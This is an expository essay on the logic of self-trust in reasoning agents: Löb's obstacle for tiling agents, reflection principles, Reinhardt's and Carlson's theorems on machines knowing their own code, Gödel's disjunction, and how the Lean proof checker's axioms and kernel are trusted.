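Weaver adapted most of these cases from work that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published in 2013 on agents that build other agents. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post announcing their draft, defines a tiling agent as one that approves building agents much like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the model, as Hibbard (2015) describes it in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, each agent takes an action, including building a successor, only if it can prove that the action achieves its goal.

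Suppose the parent and the successor both reason in T. The parent would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor will perform an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. If T proves that an action achieves the goal, then it does.
3. So whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

Step 2 is part of the reflection principle for T. By Löb's theorem, T proves this step for a particular action only if T already proves that the action achieves the goal. The parent would therefore have to approve each of the successor's actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can think of better ones. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about more intelligent future versions of itself.

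An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₁ be PA plus the reflection principle for PA, T₂ be T₁ plus the reflection principle for T₁, and T₃ be T₂ plus the reflection principle for T₂. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that reasons in T₂, which can approve one that reasons in T₁, which can approve one that reasons in PA. The last agent can't approve a successor that also uses PA, so the line of successors either ends there or continues with theories weaker than PA.

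Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests that basic tiling works if the parent proves that proofs of safety *will exist* when the successor acts, instead of proving safety directly. This is close to letting M act on Prov(A). The parent no longer needs step 2, but its designers still do, because if T is unsound, every agent in the line might have a proof that its successor's actions will be safe without any of those actions being safe.

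### Implicit commitment

Many logicians think that people who accept T are right to trust it in this way. These logicians also hold the thesis of *implicit commitment*, which owes much to Solomon Feferman, that anyone who accepts a theory is already committed to its reflection principle. Gödel argued in a 1951 lecture that a person who perceives certain axioms to be correct must also perceive that they are consistent. It would be odd to accept the axioms and rules of PA and have no opinion on whether its theorems are true.

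The reflection principle has to be a schema because arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. Its *local* form contains "if T proves A, then A" for each sentence A. Its *uniform* form contains, for each formula φ, "for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)". The uniform form is stronger because it covers all numbers at once.

Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, derive the uniform form from two principles that look much weaker:

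- **Invariance:** If a fast program can turn every proof in T into a proof of the same statement in U, and a very weak theory can verify this, then whatever T commits us to, U does too.
- **Reflection:** If a very weak theory proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of T, then T commits us to "φ(x) for every x".

For any formula φ, the argument runs as follows:

1. Consider the statements "If p is a proof of φ(n) in T, then φ(n)", one for each p and n. T proves every one of them. If p is such a proof, T proves φ(n), and if it isn't, T can confirm this by calculation.
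2. Let T′ be T with all these statements as extra axioms. Since they are redundant, a program can turn any proof in T′ into a proof in T.
3. By the second principle, T′ commits us to the general statement that for every p and n, if p is a proof of φ(n) in T, then φ(n).
4. By invariance, T commits us to this as well, and it is uniform reflection for φ.

Neither principle does this alone. Invariance holds even if a theory commits us only to itself, and for a theory T like PA, whose axioms come from schemas, the second principle alone adds nothing to what T already proves. The second principle becomes powerful when we first use invariance to rewrite the list of axioms. A critic can object to that step. She may accept every statement on an infinite list, because she can check any of them, and still hesitate to accept the generalisation.

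Nelson's doubts about induction were of this kind. Let E be elementary arithmetic, which has addition, multiplication and exponentiation but allows induction only for simple formulas. For any formula φ and number n, E proves the following by starting at 0 and taking n steps:

*If φ(0), and if for every x φ(x) implies φ(S(x)), then φ(n).*

E can also prove that it proves this for each n. Uniform reflection then gives the result for all n at once, which is the induction axiom for φ. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy showed that adding uniform reflection to such a theory yields PA. So according to the thesis, people who accept E are committed to the whole induction schema, even if they chose E because they reject that schema. Nelson accepted even less than E, but much the same argument applies to him.

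Walter Dean has used results like this against the thesis. He argued in 2015 that someone may have principled reasons for accepting a limited theory and going no further. A defender can reply that such a person accepts each proof as it comes but doesn't accept the theory as a whole. That seems a fair description of Nelson's position. The drawback is that such a person, like Weaver's machine, can't use a theorem just because she knows that a proof exists.

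Even if the thesis is true, it concerns only what accepting a theory T commits a person to, and the person can escape that commitment by giving up T. Frege accepted Basic Law V and was thereby committed to the soundness of an inconsistent system. An argument from commitment can extend whatever justification or entitlement an agent has for T to the reflection principle, but it can't supply any for T itself.

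### Turing's and Feferman's series

An agent that accepts the reflection principle for PA can add it as an axiom. The enlarged theory, PA₁, has its own reflection principle, and adding that gives PA₂. PA_ω combines all the finite stages. A program can still list the axioms of PA_ω, so Gödel's theorem applies to it too, and the next stage is PA_ω₊₁. The subscripts are ordinals, which number the positions in a series even after infinitely many steps. *The Unprovability of Consistency* describes the same construction for ZFC, using consistency statements instead of reflection principles, as far as the Church–Kleene ordinal, the first ordinal too large for any program to describe.

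Alan Turing studied such series in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939. He proved that even if each step adds only a consistency statement, every true statement of the form "every number has property F", where a program can check F for each number, has a proof in some theory at position ω + 1. Feferman proved in 1962 that with uniform reflection at each step, *every* true statement of arithmetic has a proof in some theory of the series.

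But a position such as ω + 1 doesn't determine a single theory. The theory also depends on which program lists the earlier stages, and Turing's proof exploits this. Goldbach's conjecture can serve as the example. Let a program list the axioms of a theory U while checking the even numbers one by one. As long as each is the sum of two primes, the program adds the axioms of the next finite stage. If it ever finds an exception, it adds all the axioms of a second theory, V, which consists of U and the statement "U is consistent". (The definition looks circular, but a program can refer to its own text.) V proves Goldbach's conjecture:

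1. Suppose the conjecture is false. Then the program finds an exception, and U contains the axiom "U is consistent".
2. U then proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.
3. But V has the axiom that U is consistent. So the conjecture is true.

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program never finds an exception, U combines the finite stages, and V is a legitimate theory at position ω + 1 in the series. If the conjecture is false, V is inconsistent but contains the same proof. An agent would therefore have to know that the conjecture is true to know that V belongs to the series, so the proof gives no reason to believe the conjecture.

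Feferman's theorem depends on specially chosen programs in a similar way. Feferman and Clifford Spector also proved that some ways of choosing one theory for every position leave true statements of Turing's kind without a proof. Turing understood the limitation, and hoped that mathematicians would need intuition only to recognise which series are legitimate and could leave the rest to mechanical rules.

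Feferman later looked for a series that an agent could recognise using only the theories it had already reached. In an *autonomous* series, the agent may move to a new position only after an earlier theory has proved that the ordering up to that position is well-founded, meaning that it has no infinite descending sequence. Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently calculated how far this leads in predicative mathematics, which takes the natural numbers as given and defines sets only in terms of what is already available. It stops at an ordinal called Γ₀. An agent that could see that every step in the process is legitimate would have a reason to go beyond Γ₀, but no theory in the process establishes this. Łełyk and Nicolai extend their argument to transfinite series, but along an ordering specified in advance.

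### Weaker theories and weaker beliefs

Gödel's theorem has conditions, so an agent might avoid it by using a theory that doesn't meet them. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, starts with a theory and adds one more axiom, which can be put as follows:

*There is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one.*

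If we add to PA an axiom stating that the resulting theory is consistent, the new theory proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. Willard found weak theories to which we can add such an axiom without contradiction. They treat addition and multiplication as relations between three numbers, and they don't assume that any two numbers have a product. Repeated multiplication produces large numbers much faster than repeated addition. If we start with 2 and double it n times, the result has about n binary digits, but if we square it n times, it has about 2ⁿ. Without the assumption that products always exist, these theories can't prove that some of the very large numbers used in Gödel's argument exist.

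Many of Willard's theories still prove every theorem of PA of the form "every number has F", where F is easy to check, once we restate it in their language. Those that assume that any two numbers have a sum can assert their own consistency for semantic tableaux, a method of proof that lacks modus ponens and so doesn't let proofs build on earlier theorems in the usual way. To assert it for ordinary proofs, a theory has to give up even the axiom that every number has a next one. Work by Pudlák and Robert Solovay shows that this is unavoidable if the theory keeps a few basic facts about numbers.

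An agent using such a theory proves the theory consistent by citing an axiom to that effect. Willard compares this to an instinctive faith. His own reasons for thinking the theories consistent come from proofs in stronger mathematics, which the agent couldn't carry out in its own theory.

Hibbard proposes to give up infinity. He describes arithmetic with only three numbers, 0, 1 and 2, in which 2 + 1 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. We can find out whether a statement about every x is true by checking it for 0, 1 and 2. The same procedure works for any finite domain, so every statement is either provable or refutable, and no contradiction can arise. Hibbard argues that an agent needs only finite domains, because the universe will have at most 2 to the power 10¹²⁴ possible states over the next trillion years.

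A finite theory avoids Gödel's theorem because it can't express its own consistency, which is a statement about all proofs. It can number only finitely many proofs, and Hibbard points out that an agent may produce proofs too long to have a number. The agent can't check 2 to the power 10¹²⁴ cases, so it has to look for shorter proofs from equations and procedures that describe the domain. Hibbard accepts that someone must verify these descriptions, as with any other algorithm. He is right that this is a different problem from Gödel's. But the practical side of Weaver's problem remains, because an agent may learn that a proof exists without having the time or memory to go through it.

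Another possibility is to change what we assume about belief. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, notes that Löb's proof works for belief as well as for provability if the agent can consider self-referential sentences and meets three conditions that match P1 to P3:

- It believes every theorem of the logic.
- If it believes A and believes that A implies B, then it believes B.
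- If it believes A, then it believes that it believes A.

KD45, the most common logic of belief, includes all three, along with an axiom that the agent doesn't believe contradictions. Since the agent believes every theorem, it believes that if it believes a contradiction, the contradiction is true. By Löb's theorem, it then believes a contradiction. The usual logics of knowledge fail in a similar way, because they include the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true.

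Ahrenbach proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the problem by relaxing the axioms. He is unwilling to give up the axiom that knowledge implies truth without a substantial philosophical defence, and he keeps self-reference because people plainly can think about self-referential sentences. The third condition is easier to drop. A finite agent can't have endlessly many beliefs about its beliefs, and it doesn't believe every theorem. These limits are a good reason not to apply Löb's theorem directly to human beliefs, but they don't solve the problem for a machine whose beliefs are the theorems of PA, since PA meets P1, P2 and P3 whatever we decide about belief.

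### Consistency one proof at a time

Weaver and the logician Sergei Artemov both keep PA and look for a weaker but still useful substitute for the reflection principle. Weaver adds to the theory S a predicate meaning "is assertible", roughly "has a perfect rational justification". The axioms let the agent infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. The enlarged theory then proves that each of its own theorems is assertible.

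M handles all of the cases above correctly if it may act on any statement it proves to be assertible. It can infer that A is assertible from "S proves A", and also from "A, or S proves A". If it knows that S proves F(n) for each n, it can infer that "every n has F" is assertible.

The agent has to give up some classical logic, because it can't assume that every statement is either assertible or not. It also can't infer in general that assertible statements are true. Weaver proves that if S is sound, the enlarged theory never proves a false statement of arithmetic, or that such a statement is assertible. But the proof that its theorems are assertible can be carried out even if S is unsound, so whoever lets M act on such proofs must already trust S.

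Artemov argued in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) that the consistency of PA can be expressed as an infinite series of statements instead of Gödel's single formula. For each derivation in PA, the series contains the statement that this derivation doesn't end in 0 = 1. Artemov describes a procedure that takes any derivation and produces a proof in PA of the corresponding statement, and PA can prove that the procedure always works.

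The procedure works because PA can define truth for formulas up to any fixed complexity, though not for all its formulas. A derivation is finite, so its formulas have a maximum complexity. PA can define truth for formulas up to that complexity and prove that every line of the derivation is true and that 0 = 1 is not, so 0 = 1 is not among the lines. Derivations with more complex formulas need further definitions of truth, so these proofs don't combine into one proof about all derivations.

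Artemov takes this to be a proof of consistency in the sense that mattered to Hilbert, and it doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, which is about the single formula. Critics can answer that the agent still has to infer "every derivation is harmless" from "PA proves of each derivation that it is harmless", and this inference assumes that PA is right about derivations. Weaver's example also shows that the mere existence of such proofs means little, since every theory that includes PA, even an inconsistent one, proves that it can prove each of these statements. Artemov's procedure is more informative because it explains why each derivation is harmless, but only to someone who already accepts PA's axioms as true.

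### Probability instead of proof

An agent might settle for being very confident in its theory. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted, and revises those probabilities each day as a program lists more theorems of a theory T. Each probability serves as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. The procedure must set prices so that no trader using a fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

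Two of the consequences are close to what Weaver's machine needs. If T is consistent, the agent becomes ever more confident that no proof of a contradiction from T has n or fewer symbols, however fast a program makes n grow. The agent also comes to trust its future opinions. If it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 0.9, then on that supposition it already gives the statement a probability of about 0.9 or more. It can do this without first doing all the calculations its later self will have done.

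Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the agent doesn't claim to prove that its opinions are correct. It also never becomes certain that T is consistent. If T can neither prove nor refute its own consistency, the probability the agent assigns to T's consistency settles strictly between 0 and 1. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that takes, and the procedure is far too slow to use.

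Self-trust also doesn't show that T is sound. Suppose someone builds the agent on PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The agent will become as confident in that axiom as in any other theorem, and it will trust its later opinions as much as an agent with sound axioms would.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, apply probability to the problem of building a successor. Stuart Armstrong had noticed that the obstacle from Löb's theorem doesn't affect agents that reason probabilistically, but he didn't prove that such agents would approve of successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch such results for agents that maximize expected value. Such an agent can approve a successor without proving that everything the successor does will turn out well. But the agent calculates expected value using its own probabilities, so if these are badly wrong, its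 approval is no evidence that the successor will do well.

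## Whether a machine can know which axioms it has

A machine that reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA) can't prove that PA is sound, but it can state PA's axioms. Other agents may not know which axioms they have. Most people who can add have never seen a list of the principles their arithmetic depends on, and someone who can't identify a principle can't explain why it is true.

### Whether a finite system has room for itself

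A complete description of a system seems too big to fit inside that system. It would have to describe the part of the system that holds the description, so it would contain a smaller description, which would contain a smaller one still. Buono (2026) uses this regress in *A Non-Formulable Theorem* to argue that no finite system can prove a proposition about its own limits. The system would need to represent itself, which Buono thinks requires infinitely many levels.

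But a text can contain instructions for rebuilding all of itself. For example:

*Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."*

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out exactly this text. The text includes one quoted copy of the instruction. It doesn't need a copy of that copy, because the reader writes the quoted sentence twice. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own code.

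In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved a general result of this kind, now called the recursion theorem. He showed that for any effective procedure that turns each program into another program, at least one program does exactly the same thing as the program the procedure turns it into. It follows that whatever a program can do with a text it is given, some program can do with its own complete text. Such a program can count its own lines, for instance, or list the axioms it uses. Similarly, PA can prove, for each of its axioms, that the sentence is an axiom of PA.

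*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) claims that no agent can be perfectly self-aware, but offers only a proof sketch. The recursion theorem would refute this claim if perfect self-awareness only meant having one's own complete program. The claim is more plausible if it is about the process of running the program. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. If it sets aside 900 of those bits for a record of its current state, the record can take only 2⁹⁰⁰ forms, too few to tell all the states apart. So the machine can't always keep a full record of what it is doing, but it can still store its axioms, which don't change as it runs.

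Brcic and Yampolskiy group their claim with the limits of induction, which arise because finite experience fits many different models. Such a limit would affect an agent that had to infer its program from its behavior. Any thousand theorems of PA are also theorems of PA plus another axiom, so the agent could not tell from any finite record of its output which of the two theories it uses. People are largely in this position with their own reasoning, but an agent that can read its program doesn't have to infer it.

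Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that a human could never fully understand some possible minds, because a human mind has only finitely many states and those minds have far more. But understanding a system doesn't take a separate mental state for each of its states. A program that counts from 1 to 10^(10¹⁰⁰) passes through more states than a human brain has, yet a person can explain it in one line.

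### Proving theorems about one's own limits

Buono claims more broadly that a finite system can understand a theorem about its own limits if someone communicates it, but can't originate one. This claim covers every consistent system that can represent its own sentences as numbers. Buono therefore relies on the same kind of self-representation that the regress argument is supposed to rule out.

Computers have checked proofs of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the best-known theorems about such limits. Natarajan Shankar used a program to check a proof of the first theorem in 1986, and Lawrence Paulson did the same for both in 2013. These checks alone are weak evidence against Buono, because people devised the proofs, and the proofs are about different theories from the ones the programs use.

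But Buono defines "autonomously generates" to mean only that the system has a derivation of the theorem, regardless of who found it first. PA proves a theorem about its own limits, "If PA is consistent, then PA does not prove that it is consistent." A program that listed every proof in PA, starting with the shortest, would eventually print a proof of this theorem without any help. If PA is consistent, it can't prove the same thing without the "if", because it would then also prove that there is something it doesn't prove, and therefore that it is consistent. Gödel's second theorem rules this out, and that theorem is all that remains of Buono's claim.

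Buono also gives a small example with two rules for rewriting sums, which match A1 and A2 with the terms in reverse order, and two symbols, a and b, that don't appear in the rules. The sums a + b and b + a are equal whatever numbers a and b stand for, but neither rule applies to a + b, so the rules never turn it into b + a. According to Buono, the system can't express this fact because its rules act on terms and not on the rules themselves. That is true of these two rules, but arithmetic can also code rules as numbers, so PA can prove that neither rule applies to a + b. It can prove facts about its own rules in the same way. Buono also concludes that an AI system's statements about its limitations must come from people, but it would take experiments to find out whether a language model can detect anything about its own workings.

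### Knowing one's program and trusting it

Self-description becomes a problem when the agent also trusts itself. William Reinhardt proved in 1985 that a machine can't know both which program lists its knowledge and that everything it knows is true. His theorem is about an ideal agent that knows the axioms of PA and everything that follows from what it knows. Suppose that it also knows two things about itself:

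- **Code:** Program e lists exactly the sentences that the agent knows.
- **Truthfulness:** Every sentence that the agent knows is true.

By the recursion theorem, we can write a program M that runs e and stops as soon as e lists the sentence "M never stops". Call that sentence D. M stops only if e lists D, so D amounts to the statement that e does not list D. The contradiction then follows in four steps:

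1. Suppose the agent knows D. Then e lists D, so M stops.
2. But whatever the agent knows is true, so M never stops. This contradicts step 1, so the agent doesn't know D.
3. It follows that e doesn't list D. So M never stops, and D is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the text of M and the two things the agent knows about itself. The agent can therefore follow them and come to know D, which contradicts step 2.

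The argument uses very little of the idealisation. The agent has to trust itself and program e only about D, and follow a few lines of reasoning. Suppose a neuroscientist gives a mathematician a program and convinces her that it lists every mathematical statement she will ever accept. If she also thinks she will never accept a false one, she can follow the argument and accept D. But if the program is accurate, it lists D, so M stops and D is false. At least one of her two beliefs is therefore wrong, though she can't tell from the argument which.

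### Two ways out

An agent can avoid the contradiction by not knowing its code or by not knowing that it is truthful. In 2000 Timothy Carlson proved Reinhardt's conjecture that a machine can know that it is truthful and that some program lists what it knows, as long as it doesn't know which program. Similarly, a person can know that one of the keys on a ring opens a door without knowing which one.

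The proof is difficult because "whatever I know is true" is itself one of the things the machine knows. Alexander (2013), in *Fast-collapsing theories*, explains that Carlson divides the machine's knowledge into stages numbered by ordinals. The claim that a stage contains only truths belongs to a later stage, so it is never about itself. Carlson can therefore prove, stage by stage, that everything the machine knows is true. He also shows that beyond certain points the stages agree, which lets him drop the numbers and return to a single notion of knowledge. His proof uses induction along a longer ordering than the one in Gentzen's consistency proof for PA. Alexander's proof uses a much shorter ordering, but his machine knows less about its own knowledge. For example, it may know something without knowing that it knows it.

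Carlson's result is consistent with the recursion theorem, which allows a machine to print its own code, because a machine can print a text without knowing that the text is its own code. If someone gave Carlson's machine a million programs, including its own, it could read them all and still not know which one lists what it knows. Suppose an engineer points out the right one, and the machine thereby comes to know that this program listed everything it knew. Because this knowledge is new, the program no longer lists everything the machine knows, so the machine has learned which program it used to be but still cannot know which one it is now.

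Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, shows that the other way out is also possible. For each number n, he writes down a theory that contains the axioms of PA, some axioms about knowledge and the claim "Program n lists exactly what I know". Another program can list everything that follows from this theory. The claim is false for most n, because program n does something else, such as listing the prime numbers. But the recursion theorem gives an n for which program n lists exactly what follows from the theory that mentions n, so a machine that runs this program knows its own code.

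Alexander proves that everything this machine knows is true, but the machine doesn't know that. By Löb's theorem, it knows "If I know A, then A" only for sentences A that it already knows, just as PA proves "If PA proves A, then A" only for sentences A that it proves.

How much the machine has lost depends on what justification requires. A reliabilist can say that its beliefs are justified, since its method yields only truths. Bonjour would answer that the machine itself has no reason to think its method is reliable. Carlson's machine knows that its beliefs are true, but it can't identify the axioms they rest on, so it can't examine those axioms one by one. Human mathematicians seem closer to Carlson's machine, because they generally trust their own proofs and nobody has a program that lists everything they could prove. But this trust can be misplaced, as Frege's was, because one of his axioms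 was false.

### Who can endorse whom

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, defines *total endorsement*, which combines the two kinds of knowledge in Reinhardt's theorem. Agent A totally endorses agent B if A knows that B is truthful and also knows programs that list what B knows. In these terms, Reinhardt proved that no machine totally endorses itself, though another agent might totally endorse it.

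Alexander's theorem implies that two machines can't totally endorse each other either. He ranks machines by the ordinals they know about, using programs to stand for ordinals. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. If a program prints only programs that stand for ordinals, it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of theirs. For example, a program that prints the program for 0 stands for 1, and one that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on stands for ω, the first infinite ordinal. A machine's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it knows to stand for ordinals.

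Now suppose that A totally endorses B, and that A knows the rule for which programs stand for ordinals:

1. A knows a program p that prints exactly the programs that B knows to stand for ordinals.
2. Since A knows that B is truthful, A knows that all of these programs do stand for ordinals.
3. By the rule, A knows that p stands for an ordinal too.
4. That ordinal is B's rank. A's rank is greater than every ordinal for which it knows a program, so A ranks above B.

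For instance, if B knows only the programs for 0, 1 and 2, its rank is 3. Program p then stands for 3, so A's rank is at least 4.

If each machine in a chain endorses the next, the ranks keep falling. No descending sequence of ordinals goes on forever, so the chain must end at a machine that doesn't endorse any other. It can't form a circle, since we could follow a circle forever. The sceptic's trilemma allows a chain of reasons to go on forever, circle back or stop, but Alexander's theorem allows a chain of total endorsement only to stop. A series can be endless in the other direction, with each machine endorsing the one before it, much as each theory in Turing's and Feferman's series adds a statement of trust in the theories before it.

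Alexander reports that there can be an endless series of machines in which each machine knows the code of every machine, including its own, and knows that all the earlier machines are truthful. Each lacks only the knowledge that it and the later machines are truthful.

Alexander proposes his ranking as a measure of intelligence. He argues that a machine must be more intelligent than any machine it designs if it knows the design's code and knows that the design is truthful. This would limit how long machines could go on designing better machines. But a designer doesn't need to know that its design is truthful. A machine that reasons in PA can easily write a program that reasons in ZFC and so ranks far above it, though the machine can't know that everything the program proves is true. Alexander mentions another exception, in which two machines each write part of a third and keep their parts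 secret from each other.

### Gödel's disjunction

In 1951 Gödel gave the Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society, in which he asked whether human mathematicians could be machines. He concluded that at least one of two claims is true:

- Even in pure mathematics, the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine.
- There are mathematical problems that the human mind can never solve.

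The problems he had in mind are about whether certain equations have whole-number solutions. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, takes "the human mind" to mean an ideal mathematician without the limits of actual people, and assumes she proves only truths. Suppose the first claim is false, so some program lists exactly the statements she can prove. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, there is a true statement that isn't on the list. Its negation is false, so it isn't on the list either. She can therefore neither prove nor refute the statement, so the second claim is true.

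Gödel added that in this case the mind would be a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning". The mathematician could never recognise the theory of her own mind as correct. Her mind would still seem inexhaustible, because she could go beyond any theory that she did recognise as correct.

Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine and that it can solve every mathematical problem, but he didn't think he had proved either claim. J. R. Lucas in 1961 and Roger Penrose in 1989 argued that the incompleteness theorems do show that the mind is not a machine. Koellner answers that their argument works only for theories that mathematicians can recognise as correct. Recognising that a theory is correct may be very hard even when the theory is easy to write down. For example, PA plus the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, is consistent only if the hypothesis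 is true. To judge of each theory whether it is consistent, mathematicians would have to be able to solve all problems of this kind. No machine can do that, so Lucas and Penrose would be assuming their conclusion if they assumed that mathematicians can.

Koellner also puts the assumptions of the debate into a formal theory called EAT, which has axioms for arithmetic, for truth and for what the ideal mathematician can prove. EAT proves Gödel's disjunction. But Reinhardt showed that EAT is consistent with her being a machine, so it can't prove that she isn't one. By Carlson's theorem, EAT is even consistent with her knowing that she is a machine. Proving Gödel's first claim therefore requires stronger assumptions than EAT's, and Koellner thinks EAT already includes everything that Lucas and Penrose assume.

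Koellner grants that the ideal mathematician knows every truth of logic, including those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles, although he considers this idealisation unjustified. Without some idealisation, the disjunction is almost uninformative, because an actual person accepts only finitely many mathematical statements in her life, and a program can list any finite set.

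The answer also depends on whose proofs count. Williamson argued that for every mathematical truth there could be creatures who know it and can use it as an axiom. If he is right, no program can list everything that at least one such creature could prove. This resembles Gödel's first claim, but each creature could still be a machine.

Gödel thought that if some problems are unsolvable, mathematics can't be entirely our own creation, because a creator necessarily knows all the properties of what he creates. That premise about creators seems wrong, since people invented chess and nobody knows whether White can force a win. Someone can likewise choose a set of axioms, understand each one and know very little about what follows from them.

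### A limit for fallible reasoners

Real mathematicians also make mistakes. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, cites two proofs of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879 and 1880, that other mathematicians took more than ten years to refute. Gödel's argument doesn't apply to such reasoners, because the incompleteness theorems limit only consistent theories. Charlesworth therefore looks for a limit that applies to reasoners who are sometimes wrong.

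He treats an agent as a function from questions to answers. The agent may be mistaken or inconsistent, and it may not answer at all. Only its first answer to a question counts, and it gets no outside help. According to his theorem, either no program can reproduce the agent's answers, or there is a particular question that the agent can't answer correctly. That question asks which of two statements is true, "Program m stops" or "Program m does not stop".

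If a program S does reproduce the agent's answers, we can use S to construct m. By the recursion theorem, m can refer to its own text, so it can put the question about itself to S and then do the opposite of what S answers:

- If S answers that m stops, m runs forever.
- If S answers that m does not stop, m stops.

Either answer is false. If the agent gives some other answer or none, it still hasn't given the true statement.

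The limit Charlesworth calls a "blind spot" is narrower than the name suggests. The agent can't give the true statement as its first answer to this one question. As Charlesworth notes, the agent might answer "true" if it were shown only the true statement and asked whether it was true. It could also work out what m does from its own wrong answer, as could a bystander who knew that answer. A person is in a similar position when asked, "Will you answer no to this question?" She can't correctly answer yes or no, but she isn't failing to understand some hidden fact about herself.

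Charlesworth accepts that his theorem applies even to a rock, which never answers anything, but he still concludes from the theorem that nothing can fully comprehend its own inputs and outputs. He takes his standard of understanding from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote that people don't really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. But an agent that had written an accurate simulation of itself would meet that standard. Charlesworth can deny that this agent fully comprehends itself only by counting its failure on the question about m as a gap in its understanding. That gap is very small, since the agent might know what every line of the simulation does.

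Yampolskiy cites an earlier theorem of Charlesworth's about self-comprehension and infers that a system that doesn't comprehend itself could not explain itself. This doesn't follow if the system lacks only the answer to a question like the one about m, because it could still explain its other answers. Charlesworth's agent doesn't need to have axioms. If it does, it may know exactly which ones its other answers depend on and still get the question about m wrong.

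## Whether the beliefs of artificial systems are justified

BonJour held that a belief is justified only if the agent has its own reasons for it, while reliabilists hold that it is enough for a reliable method to produce the belief. Artificial systems make good test cases for this dispute because researchers can inspect them more closely than people. A proof checker has its axioms in writing. A language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, has no list of premises, but researchers can change the numbers inside it and see which answers change.

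### The axioms Lean prints

Lean is a proof checker that Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. Someone writes a statement and a proof in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel checks the proof. A proof of 36 + 59 = 95 takes one line, and a second line asks which axioms it uses:

```
theorem sum : 36 + 59 = 95 := rfl
#print axioms sum
```

The word `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", makes the kernel compute both sides and check that they are the same. The second line makes Lean print that `sum` does not depend on any axioms.

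To find this out, Lean looks up every definition and theorem that the proof uses, then everything those use, until nothing new turns up. It prints any axioms it meets on the way. For a typical theorem in mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, there are three:

- **propext:** two statements that imply each other are equal.
- **Quot.sound:** if we group objects by a relation, related objects count as equal in the result.
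- **Classical.choice:** a form of the axiom of choice, which supplies a member of any type that has one.

The list also shows when a proof is unfinished. A user can fill a gap in a proof with the word `sorry`, and Lean will provisionally accept the theorem. The axiom `sorryAx` then appears in the list for that theorem and for every theorem that relies on it, even if the gap is in a minor result many steps back. However, the list covers only one proof of a theorem. If it includes the axiom of choice, another proof may not need it.

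The list for 36 + 59 = 95 is empty because the command prints only axioms, and the sum rests on the rules of Lean's kernel instead. A1 and A2 are the two clauses of Lean's definition of addition, and induction comes with its definition of the natural numbers. The kernel's rules permit such definitions and are used to compute with them. Every reasoner has to follow some rules, as Carroll's Tortoise showed, and in Lean the rules cover most of elementary arithmetic.

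### Trusting the kernel

Nobody has to trust whatever found the proof, which may be a language model using a method that usually fails, because the kernel will reject the proof if a step is wrong. But people do have to trust the kernel. To check 36 + 59, it calls a fast library for arithmetic with large numbers instead of applying A2 fifty-nine times. An error in the kernel, that library, the compiler or the processor could let a false statement through. Programmers have therefore written independent checkers, including Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean, which is written in Lean itself. If two separately written checkers accept a proof, a bug in only one of them can't be the reason. The tactic `native_decide` requires more trust because it runs a compiled program and accepts the result, which Lean records as an additional axiom.

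A perfect kernel would be little use if Lean's rules and axioms led to a contradiction. In his thesis *The Type Theory of Lean* (2019), Carneiro showed that they don't, provided a certain extension of ZFC is consistent. The extension adds, for each number n, the axiom that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that the usual operations on sets can't produce them from smaller ones, and unless ZFC is inconsistent, it can't prove that even one exists. Lean needs them because it sorts its types into an endless series of universes, each containing the ones before it.

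Carneiro also explains that a much weaker assumption would not be enough, because for each n, Lean can construct a model of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. Trusting all of Lean therefore requires assuming somewhat more than ordinary set theory, though most set theorists consider the extra assumption modest. His thesis describes Lean 3, and Lean 4 has since added some rules. As Gödel's theorem leads us to expect, Lean can't justify this trust by proving its own consistency. But a contradiction in Lean's universes would give us almost no reason to doubt that 36 + 59 = 95, because we can check that sum by counting pebbles.

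A checker also can't verify that a formal statement means what its reader thinks it means. Lean defines division so that 1/0 = 0, because it is convenient for division to always have a result. The kernel will accept a proof of "1/0 = 0", and someone who doesn't know the definition will think that Lean has proved something absurd. This kind of mistake is much harder to notice in a long definition.

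### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that the public can't use. Many, but not all, come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warns in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

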